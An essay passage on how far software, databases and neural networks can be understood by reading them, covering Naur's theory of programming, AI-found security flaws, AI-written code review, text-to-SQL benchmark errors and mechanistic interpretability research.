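In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers who create a program acquire a theory of it that is not in its text. They can explain how each part relates to the program's job in the world, why it is written the way it is, and how to change it when the job changes. Naur thought that documents could never fully express this theory, because much of it is the ability to recognize when a new demand resembles something the program already does.

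Naur's main evidence was a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend to a larger language. The second group had the full source code, extensive documentation, and advice from the first group. Even so, they often proposed patches that would have ruined the design, and the first group saw at once how to make the same changes simply, using what was already there. Years later, after the first group had stopped giving advice, Naur found that other programmers had buried the original structure under additions.

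Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He advised against trying to revive such a program from its text and documents, and thought a new team should start again from the original problem. This goes further than Weizenbaum, who described systems that nobody understood but did not claim that nobody could learn to understand them.

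One compiler is weak evidence for such a strong claim, and the reconstruction of the 6502 processor by three outsiders is evidence against it. But they recovered only the mechanism. The chip doesn't record why its designers preferred one layout to another, which is the kind of knowledge Naur had in mind. Similarly, if the person who set the bank's overdraft limit to zero has left and the comment is missing, a new programmer can see exactly what the rule does and still not know whether it is safe to change.

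### Reading in public

Supporters of open-source software, which anyone may read, have long argued that publishing code makes up for the limits of individual readers. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed that SSH, a program for logging in to other computers, was using too much processor time. Logins took about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a data compression package that almost every Linux system includes, and recalled an odd warning from a memory-checking tool some weeks earlier. Someone had planted a back door in the package, apparently a contributor who had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust. Freund published his discovery on 29 March, five weeks after the first affected version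 came out and before the back door had reached most stable Linux systems.

Freund started reading the code because a program was slow. Reading the public repository alone would not have revealed the whole back door, since one piece was only in the packaged files that distributors downloaded. Open code still helped him, because he could trace the delay from one program into another and see what had changed. With closed software, he might have been able to measure the delay but not find its cause.

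Nobody was trying to conceal the flaws that AI models reported in 2026 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, and some had been in its public code for decades. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account by AISLE, the company that found them. According to AISLE, three of the twelve flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, and one was older than OpenSSL itself, inherited from an earlier library. Expert teams had audited the code for more than 20 years, and automatic tools had tested it with random inputs for millions of hours of processor time. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE researchers with finding a recent flaw, published on 27 January 2026, but the ages of the old flaws come from AISLE.

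Anthropic reported that tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports another flaw, 16 years old, in the video software FFmpeg.

Firefox is the best-documented case, because its own developers counted and fixed the flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes 271 security bugs that the AI model found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them highly serious. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, including those found by people and other tools. A sample of the reports includes a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one.

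Another bug in the sample was easy to overlook because each rule involved makes sense when read by itself. A web page can make a table cell span several rows, and Firefox stored the number of rows in 16 bits, which can hold values up to 65,535. It normally reduced larger numbers to fit. But a page can also give the number as 0, which means "to the end of the table", and Firefox didn't apply the limit in that case. If the table had more than 65,535 rows, the stored number overflowed.

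Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked only 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (about 90%) to be real but only 1,094 to be high or critical, so the model overstated the severity of many. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 that the projects had patched. Anthropic sells these models, but the outside checks and Mozilla's fixes make it hard to dismiss the findings as advertising.

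A programmer can understand how a program works and still miss an unusual case, so thousands of old flaws don't show that nobody understood the code. They do show that people had not predicted what it would do, even where they had read it carefully for years. They also show that the necessary information was in the text all along, and that a more patient reader could find it. (The models did not rely on reading alone. Mozilla's system also wrote test cases and ran them to see whether a suspected bug was real.)

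### When the programmer is a model

People who read old OpenSSL code could at least assume that another person had written it for a reason. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic is an AI company that builds its own coding tools, so the figure is a poor guide to other firms. Its staff disagree about the code's quality, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Claude also automatically reviews each proposed change.

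Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude produces it. It quotes an employee who says that on some days everything breaks, they don't understand why, and they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Naur might have recognised the complaint, because the code usually works but the person in charge of it has not built a theory of it.

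He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured what happened to review at a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can inspect before they go into the shared code. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and developers were submitting twice as many as in early 2025. Over the study, review changed as follows:

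| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, and this share stayed nearly the same. An approval doesn't prove that anyone understood the change.

The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes than before, and developers didn't make an unusual number of fixes after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. Naur's compiler, for example, kept working while its structure disappeared.

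Results from open-source projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, in AI-related projects at 224 organisations, the rate of review by someone other than the author was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that projects closed most joint human and AI contributions without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code, who are the least likely to have a theory of the program, got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

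### A million lines in eleven days

An extreme case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to rewrite it from the programming language Zig into Rust. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.) He wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had kept causing crashes. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and he thought a small team would have needed a year to rewrite it. The work took 11 days and added more than a million lines. A person reading one line per second without stopping would need slightly longer than that to read them all.

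Sumner did not try to read them all. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and checked the resulting guide himself. One copy of Claude then translated each file, and at least two others, which saw the changes but not the first copy's reasoning, looked for mistakes. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions and had Claude redo the work instead of correcting the code by hand. The final check was a test suite that people had built up for the old version, with about a million assertions. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the new version was already in wide use by July.

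The conditions here were favourable for AI authorship. The design was still largely the work of people, and Sumner had the translation follow the old code closely so that his team could still find their way around it. The tests also specified in detail what the program should do. A new program that a model writes from a one-line request has neither a familiar structure nor detailed tests.

Code written by a neural network breaks the premise that people designed every component. Perhaps nobody decided why a particular function exists, so a reader who wants to know the reason may have nobody to ask. But the code is still ordinary source code, in a language that people invented, with names and perhaps comments, and a programmer can read any line and ask what would happen if it changed. None of this is true of the weights of the network that wrote it. A program's form therefore matters more for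 legibility than who wrote it.

### Using AI to read old code

The same models can also help people with code whose programmers left long ago. Morgan Stanley told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that a tool it had built on OpenAI's models had described nine million lines of old code in plain English, so that programmers could rewrite them in modern languages. The bank estimated that this saved 280,000 hours. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. Both time estimates come from the companies themselves, and neither company tested whether its staff understood the code better afterwards.

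He and colleagues found that developers who adopted AI submitted about 44% more changes to code collections created since 2022, but only about 12% more to older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. The newer collections also used more modern languages, so age may not explain the difference.

Two experiments measured understanding directly. In 2024 Daye Nam and colleagues gave 32 people unfamiliar code to work on, with either web search or a tool that used a language model to explain the code on the screen. People with the tool completed more of the tasks, but the researchers found no significant gain in their understanding of the code. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a trial in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group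 67%. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things did better than those who let it write the code.

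## What can be learned by reading a database?

A database looks like the easiest part of a computer to read. Its schema declares how it is organised, and anyone with permission can ask for any stored value in SQL, the language that most databases use for queries, and get back exactly what somebody put in. For the bank from the earlier examples, this query lists every overdrawn customer:

`SELECT name, balance FROM accounts WHERE balance < 0;`

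The database software may check the rows one by one or use an index to jump to the right ones. Both methods give the same answer, so the reader can ignore the difference.

Now suppose the table also has a column that the schema declares as `status INTEGER`. A new analyst asks which values it holds and how many accounts have each:

| status | accounts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 412,306 |
| 1 | 38,114 |
| 2 | 5,920 |
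| 9 | 61 |

The counts are exact, but she can't tell from them what the numbers mean. She can look for clues in the other columns. If accounts with a 0 have recent payments, those with a 1 have had none for a year and those with a 2 are all empty, she might guess "active", "dormant" and "closed". The 61 accounts with a 9 have nothing obvious in common. She finds that the program that calculates interest skips them, using the line `if (status == 9) continue;`, but she doesn't know why. Perhaps a court has frozen these accounts, or the owners have died, or programmers made them up for testing. The person who chose the number may be the only one who knows. If the bank's director asks how many customers there are, the answer depends on what a 9 means.

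The designer could have prevented this with a comment in the schema or a small table that lists the codes, but databases don't require either.

### Companies that struggle to read their own data

Newer systems have this problem too. In *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) report that OpenAI has 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 employees who use them. One employee complains of spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ, since some include logged-out users and some don't. Xu and colleagues write that column names and past queries show a table's structure and how people use it, but its "true meaning lives in the code that produces it".

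They therefore built an AI tool that reads this code, as well as experts' notes, staff chat and internal documents. It also saves corrections from its users, because some rules are hard to find in any of those places. For example, it couldn't pick out the data for one experiment until it had the exact text to look for.

In another case, the records showed a dip in the use of one ChatGPT feature in December 2025 because a logging fault that began on 13 November had missed some of the activity. The database returned what the log had recorded, so reading the table more carefully would not have revealed the mistake.

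Past queries can partly replace missing documentation. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system that works out how tables fit together from logs of earlier queries. If hundreds of queries match a column called `branch` in one table with a column called `code` in another, the two probably refer to the same thing. In a trial on a company's 240 tables, experts preferred the system's queries 70% of the time. But a log records only what people did, so if every earlier analyst forgot to leave out the accounts with status 9, a system that learns from the log would probably include them too.

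### Questions, queries and wrong answers

Researchers can measure part of the gap between a database's schema and what its data means. They give an AI model the database and a question in ordinary language, have it write a query, and compare the query's result with that of a reference query written by a person.

GPT-4o scored 86.6% on Spider, an early test with 200 databases. It scored only 10.1% on a successor that draws on real business databases, many with over 1,000 columns, according to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*. Systems have improved quickly since then, and by the end of May 2026 the best score on one version of the new test, Spider 2.0-Snow, was 90.31%.

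However, Spider 2.0-Snow comes with well-prepared documentation, which many companies don't have. *GROUND* (2026) reports that models which excel on public tests did poorly on BEAVER, a test built from private company databases. For *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,066 questions, most of which depend on business knowledge such as a company's own definition of a metric. The best system scored 15.9% on the English version, even with long business documents to consult. Missing documentation can't fully explain that score, because the systems also failed to find the right passage or to apply it.

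Even the 90% is hard to interpret, because many of the reference answers were wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports faults in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public answers. The organisers revised the answers after this audit began. The audit also found faults in 263 of 498 examples from BIRD, another widely used test. Some of these questions were ambiguous, but the most common cause, in 152 examples, was that the people who wrote the answers had misunderstood the data or the schema.

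One BIRD database describes schools in California and has a column called `rtype`, which its annotators labelled "unuseful". The column distinguishes schools from school districts, so a query about schools that ignores it can return a district. Another database stores lap times as text. Text sorting puts "11:00" before "2:05", because 1 comes before 2, so an eleven-minute lap ranks as faster than a two-minute one. In a third case, an annotator left out racing drivers marked "+1 Lap", not knowing that this means they finished one lap behind the leader.

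This is better evidence than the models' scores, because the annotators could read the whole schema and query every row. Still, a more careful reader could have worked out some of the meaning from the data alone, as the auditors did with `rtype`. Understanding "+1 Lap", however, required some knowledge of motor racing.

Jin and Zhu also corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 of which needed changes, and reran 16 systems. One rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, largely because correct queries had been scored as wrong against the original answers. Experts disagree on how many errors BIRD contains. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a separate check of BIRD's development set that corrected 412 of the 1,534 questions, or about 27%. BIRD gives a human score of 92.96%, but that also measures agreement with answers that other people wrote.

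### Patterns that nobody entered

A reader who knows what every column in a bank's database means can still miss patterns across the rows. For example, most of the overdrawn customers might work for one firm that pays wages late. A query that counts overdrawn accounts by employer would reveal the firm in a second, but someone has to think of running it. A table with 40 columns has about a trillion combinations of columns to compare, and many of the patterns in them would be due to chance.

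Some combinations of details in a database can identify people even when their names have been removed. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency released hospital records of state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the Cambridge voter list for $20. Both sets of records gave each person's date of birth, sex and postcode. She matched them and found the medical record of the state's governor, William Weld.

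A rough calculation shows why this works. An American postcode area has about 10,000 residents on average. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make 58,400 combinations. If people were spread evenly over these, the chance that none of a resident's 9,999 neighbours shared his or her combination would be

(1 − 1/58,400)⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 84%

Sweeney estimated in 2000 that 87% of Americans were unique in this way. Philippe Golle, another computer scientist, put the figure at 63% in 2006. By either estimate, removing names does not make most people anonymous.

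Neither set of records contained a link between the governor and his diagnosis. But the link was not hidden structure in the sense of organisation that affects what a system does, because the hospital database would have returned the same rows whether or not anyone could identify the patients. Patterns in the data could affect what a system does if the bank trained a network on its accounts to decide who gets a loan. The network might then turn down people who work for the firm that pays late, although the firm appears in neither the schema nor the code.

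### Text that people can search but not read

The training text of a language model is much too large for anyone to read. Most AI companies keep theirs private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models. For one of them, the data comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Looking at one document per second, day and night, would take a century.

A computer can search all of it in seconds. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that takes a model's response and finds passages that also appear, word for word, in its training data. It relies on sorting the text in advance. Take the text "to be or not to be". Starting from each word in turn and reading to the end gives six pieces, which go into alphabetical order:

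1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

Every place where "to be" occurs is now in one block of the list. A computer can find the block by looking at the middle of the list, deciding which half to keep, and repeating. A list of 4.6 trillion entries takes only about 42 halvings. If a phrase doesn't occur in the text, the computer can use the list to find the longest part that does, starting from the first word. "To be fair" would belong between the fifth and sixth entries, and comparing it with those two shows that the longest match is "to be".

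The tool does this from every position in the response and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It then estimates how unusual each remaining match is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. A long match, or one with rare words, gets a very low number. The tool keeps the matches with the lowest numbers (23 of them for a response of 458 tokens) and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds.

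When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found documents with the same words. A user can open them and judge whether the source is reliable. The match shows that the training data contained this wording and that the model did not invent it. It does not show that any of those documents caused the response, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. The tool compares texts without examining the network's weights. Thousands of other pages may give the same fact in different words, and the model might have answered identically without the matching ones.

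The direct way to check would be to retrain the model without those documents. Other methods need less computation and estimate the effect from gradients, which show how each training example changes the weights, but Liu and colleagues consider even these too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. In another example, an OLMo model solved a math competition problem, and one line of its calculation also appeared in the training data. The match doesn't show whether the model recalled the line or worked it out.

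The lack of a match doesn't prove much either. A model could copy the line `total = price * quantity` but rename the variables to get `cost = rate * units`, which leaves no long passage to match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with names changed this way. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top.

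### Do networks only house data?

In a preprint, Guest and colleagues argue that neural networks, like databases, only store data, perhaps in compressed form. One reply is that compression requires an algorithm, and the data doesn't determine which. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, mentions two common ones. Huffman coding gives the shortest codes to the most frequent symbols, while Lempel-Ziv-Welch replaces repeated sequences with references to entries in a list. They turn the same file into different bytes. But this example is not enough to refute the preprint, because both methods restore the original file exactly. Someone who only wants the contents can ignore the method, just as a bank clerk can ignore how the database finds a row.

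A network can't work like that. The OLMo model above has 32 billion weights and about 144 training tokens for each of them, far too many to keep word for word. People also ask it things that its training text never covered, and then the method affects the answer. Suppose the data consists of three pairs: 1 goes with 1, 2 with 4, and 3 with 9. Three systems could hold this data perfectly and still disagree about 4:

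- A table has no row for 4 and returns nothing.
- The rule *n*² gives 16.
- The rule *n*² + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) gives 22.

Nobody could tell from the three pairs which system they were dealing with.

A network can change methods during training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its examples, then suddenly starts to get new cases right. By several measures, it usually becomes simpler inside at about the same time, as if it had replaced a list with a rule. The training data stays the same throughout, so a description of the data can't explain the change. Researchers have mostly studied grokking in small networks with artificial tasks, and large language models do memorise some passages. But even a few clear cases show that a network can do more than store its data.

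Getting a fact out of a network also differs from looking up a row:

| | Database | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a stored fact | returns the stored value | may depend on the wording |
| Asking for something never stored | returns no row | may give a correct answer or a plausible invention |
| Listing everything it holds | one query per table | no known method |
| Correcting one fact | change one value | may alter other answers |

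In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. A table with one column for parents and another for children answers both questions equally well. Both questions depend on the same fact, so the difference must come from how the network learned and used it.

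A network does only house data, as the preprint says, if its weights count as data because they are numbers in a file. By that standard, so does every program. The three bytes that pick out overdrawn accounts, C1 E8 1F, are also numbers in a file, and a reader can't tell what they do without knowing what the processor does with them.

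## What can be read in a neural network whose every number is known?

In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a language model called Kimi K2.5 for anyone to download. It has about a trillion weights. The code that runs it and the description of its architecture are also public, so anyone with enough hardware can look up each weight, run the model on any text and record every activation. People who buy a processor don't get that much information about it. Reading all the model's weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years, although the model uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token.

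The download does not include the training data, which Moonshot has not published. The weights come in matrices with names like `layers.12.mlp.experts.87.down_proj`. The name gives the matrix's place in the architecture, much as a name in a netlist identifies one gate among millions. The matrix contains millions of numbers, such as 0.0137 and −0.0042, without labels or comments.

### Weights as a binary

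People who study old software often have only the binary, and have to work out from it what the program does. In June 2022 Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, argued that understanding a neural network is much the same job. He matched the two item by item:

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| reverse engineering | mechanistic interpretability |
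| binary | weights |
| processor | architecture |
| memory | activations |
| variable | unit or feature |

A weight of 0.0137, like a byte in a binary, has no meaning until the architecture specifies which activation it multiplies and where the result goes. Activations correspond to a program's memory because they change with every input. Features are supposed to divide up the activations as variables divide up memory, with each variable holding one thing, such as a customer's balance.

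Olah thinks that finding the features is the central task. His argument starts from the fact that an image classifier, like a 64-bit adder, has too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Someone reading a binary has the same problem and avoids it by reading the instructions instead, which are finite. A network's weights are also finite. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but people have eventually made sense of very large binaries, such as whole operating systems.

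However, a reader can understand instructions only by knowing what they act on. The line `y = x + 5;` could add a fee to a debt or five minutes to a cooking time. Similarly, a weight connects one activation to another, so its meaning depends on what those activations mean. If the bank's network had one unit for "salary is late" and another for "will be overdrawn next month", a large positive weight between them would be easy to interpret. Olah says that a program written as one giant function might be difficult to follow, but one whose memory didn't divide into variables with coherent meanings would be "terrifying".

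The comparison between a neural network and a compiled program is weakest here. Anyone who takes apart a binary knows that it contains variables, because a programmer put them there, but nobody knows whether training divides a network's activations into parts that people can understand separately. Olah says only that mechanistic interpretability needs this to be true, and he admits that "feature" is hard to define. Defining a feature as a property that people can put into words leaves out any that people don't understand, while defining it as any function of the input makes "a car or a cat" as much a feature as "a car".

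The individual units of a neural network may be readable. Many networks apply a function such as "replace negative numbers with zero" to each unit separately, which should encourage training to give each unit its own job. Similarly, processors handle memory in bytes, which encourages programmers to keep one thing in each byte. Researchers have found units in an image network that respond to curves or to cars, but also many that respond to several unrelated things.

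### Five features in two numbers

The usual explanation for such units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to store five features in two activations, and found that training often arranged the features like the corners of a regular pentagon.

Suppose the bank's network does this with five facts about a customer. Each is a direction in a plane, 72 degrees from the next:

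| Feature | Angle | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| late salary | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| new address | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| lost card | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| tax refund | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| name change | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for a feature, a later unit multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's row and adds the results. For a customer whose only feature is a late salary, the activations are 1 and 0. The five checks give 1 for late salary, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. The 0.31 is the cosine of 72 degrees, which measures how much neighbouring features overlap. The network can remove this overlap by subtracting 0.31 from every result and replacing negative numbers with zero. That leaves 0.69 for late salary and zero for the rest, so two activations have stored five features.

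The method fails when two features occur together. If the salary is late and the customer has also lost a card, the two rows add up to 0.19 and 0.59. This is exactly 0.62 times the row for a new address, so the network detects a new address and misses both real facts. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. If each of the five features applied independently to one customer in a hundred, only about one customer in a thousand would have two or more.

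One activation on its own doesn't show which features are present. If the first is 0.31, the customer may have a new address or a new name, or the network may be responding weakly to a late salary. All five features affect that activation, so neither it nor a weight applied to it has a single meaning. The reader has to look at directions that combine both activations, and the file doesn't list them.

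Large networks have room for far more features. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 activations typically overlap by only about 0.01, so the space can hold many more than 10,000 features with little interference.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find these directions. It takes the activations *x* of the network under study, turns them into a much longer list of numbers *f*, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

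f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *V* and *c* to make the following as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part penalises mistakes in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Training therefore favours directions of which only a few are needed for any one input. Researchers then collect texts that make a feature active and try to identify what those texts have in common.

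In 2024 Anthropic used this method on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features. One feature was active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, or photographs of it. When the researchers increased that feature's activity, the model mentioned the bridge in answers about other things.

An autoencoder can also rebuild activations perfectly and still give the wrong features. For the customer with a late salary and a lost card, "new address" at a strength of 0.62 rebuilds both numbers exactly and incurs a smaller training penalty than the two true features together. In this example, the bank's network also produces the same output for either explanation, since its later units receive the same two numbers. Researchers also have to choose how many features to look for, and a longer list often splits one feature into several narrower ones.

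Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found the results disappointing, according to its paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team reports that the errors in reconstructing activations are significant and show no sign of going away. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar kinds of data better than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. The team still considers autoencoders a powerful way to find things that nobody thought to look for, such as features for whether a model recognises a name. But it thinks researchers who already know what they want to study do better to collect examples of it.

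Even with a perfect list of features, a reader would still have to find out what the network does with them.

### Addition on a dial

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues recovered the whole algorithm that a small network had learned for addition modulo 113, one of the clearest cases of such a recovery. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 = 37. The researchers trained the network on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to answer the others correctly.

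They found that it converts each number into angles. For a whole number *k*, it represents *a* by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, and does the same for *b*. It then adds the angles by multiplying these values, as in the school formula

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

It then computes the cosine of 2πk(a + b − c)/113 for every possible answer *c*. The cosine equals 1, its maximum, when *c* is correct.

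With a single *k*, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. For *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gives an angle of 14 × 8 = 112 steps, one short of the 113 in a full turn, and its cosine is 0.998. The network therefore used five values of *k* and added the results, and only the correct answer scores 1 for all five. For *k* = 35, another of the five, the same wrong answer gives an angle close to half a turn and a cosine of −0.99.

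The researchers tested this by changing the network. Removing the parts that carried any of the five values made its answers worse, while removing what didn't fit the algorithm did no harm. Nobody had programmed the network to use trigonometry. People discovered the algorithm by reading the network, and it gives correct answers for pairs that weren't in the training data. But the task was purely mathematical, and the researchers knew the right answer for every input.

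### A network with 432 weights

It's hard to say when anyone has understood even a small network completely. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, published a set of tiny networks as a test. One family learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. According to *AlgZoo*, the largest network ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

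The smallest in the family has 10 weights and handles lists of two. ARC's researchers also built a perfect version by hand, in which two units end up holding

max(0, x₂ − x₁) and max(0, x₁ − x₂)

If the first is positive, x₂ is larger and x₁ must be the second-largest. If the second is positive, x₁ is larger and x₂ must be the second-largest. The trained network does nearly the same, but its weights are slightly off, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC's researchers calculated that error rate from the weights.

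They could not do this for a network with 432 weights, which handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, but they worked out roughly what five of its 16 units do. One holds the largest number up to the previous step, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded that maximum. Two more hold maximums measured relative to the latest number. The fifth holds a maximum that leaves out one of the recent numbers, which is useful because it falls below the overall maximum only when the missing number was the largest.

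The researchers used this idea to design their own network, which is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other 11 units have many more connections, and the researchers couldn't match those units to anything in their design.

For ARC, understanding the network means having an explanation that lets someone calculate its accuracy by reasoning from the weights, as precisely as testing on random lists would with the same amount of computation. Most people mean less than that by "understanding", since a mechanic can understand an engine without being able to calculate how often it will fail to start. But under this standard, researchers can't explain the five easy units and assume that the rest don't matter. Kimi K2.5 has more than two billion times as many weights as this network, and its task is much less well defined.

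### Tracing one answer

Most research on large models aims to explain particular answers instead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method in detail.

Language models like this one are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another. The layers in between contain ordinary units and work on each position separately. The method goes roughly as follows:

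1. Train a replacement for the ordinary units, made of features instead. For Haiku there were 30 million. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations, the replacement has to imitate what the layers do to their input.
2. Run both on one prompt. Wherever the replacement gives a different result from the original, add a correction, which nobody can interpret.
3. Copy the original's attention, meaning how much each position draws on every other, and treat it as fixed.
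4. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects each later one and the answer, and draw the result as a graph.
5. Discard the features and connections that hardly affect the answer, and group those that remain by hand.

For one prompt, about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. The Dallas features also connected directly to "Austin", so the model used both this shortcut and the longer route through Texas.

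The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, those for Texas became weaker too, and the model named the capital of another state. They then ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin.

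The method sometimes gave results its users had not expected. When they asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. They had thought the model would choose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

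Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The published examples are selected successes. Because the method copies the attention patterns, it can't explain why the model drew on one word and not another. The researchers also warn that anyone who used the method to check a model for dangerous reasoning would have a significant chance of missing that reasoning.

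Each graph also explains the answer to only one prompt, whereas a programmer who reads `balance < 0` knows what that check will do for every account. The Dallas graph does not show what the Texas features do for other prompts, and one of them is also active in texts about Texan law, which has little to do with Dallas.

### Networks with most connections removed

If overlapping features make networks hard to read, one could train networks with less overlap. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the networks with the fewest connections, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit could read from and write to just a few places.

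They trained these networks on Python programs and gave them 20 simple tasks. In one, the network had to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the part of the network responsible for each task, called a circuit, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task when every other unit was held at its average value. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

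The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. (Gao and colleagues count the places where a unit reads or writes as separate nodes.) It works in two steps:

- One early unit is active for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- At the end of the text, an attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it. This tells the network which mark to write.

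A person can follow this explanation as easily as a few lines of code. But the main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation covers only 9 of them. The network presumably uses the other 32 when it processes other texts.

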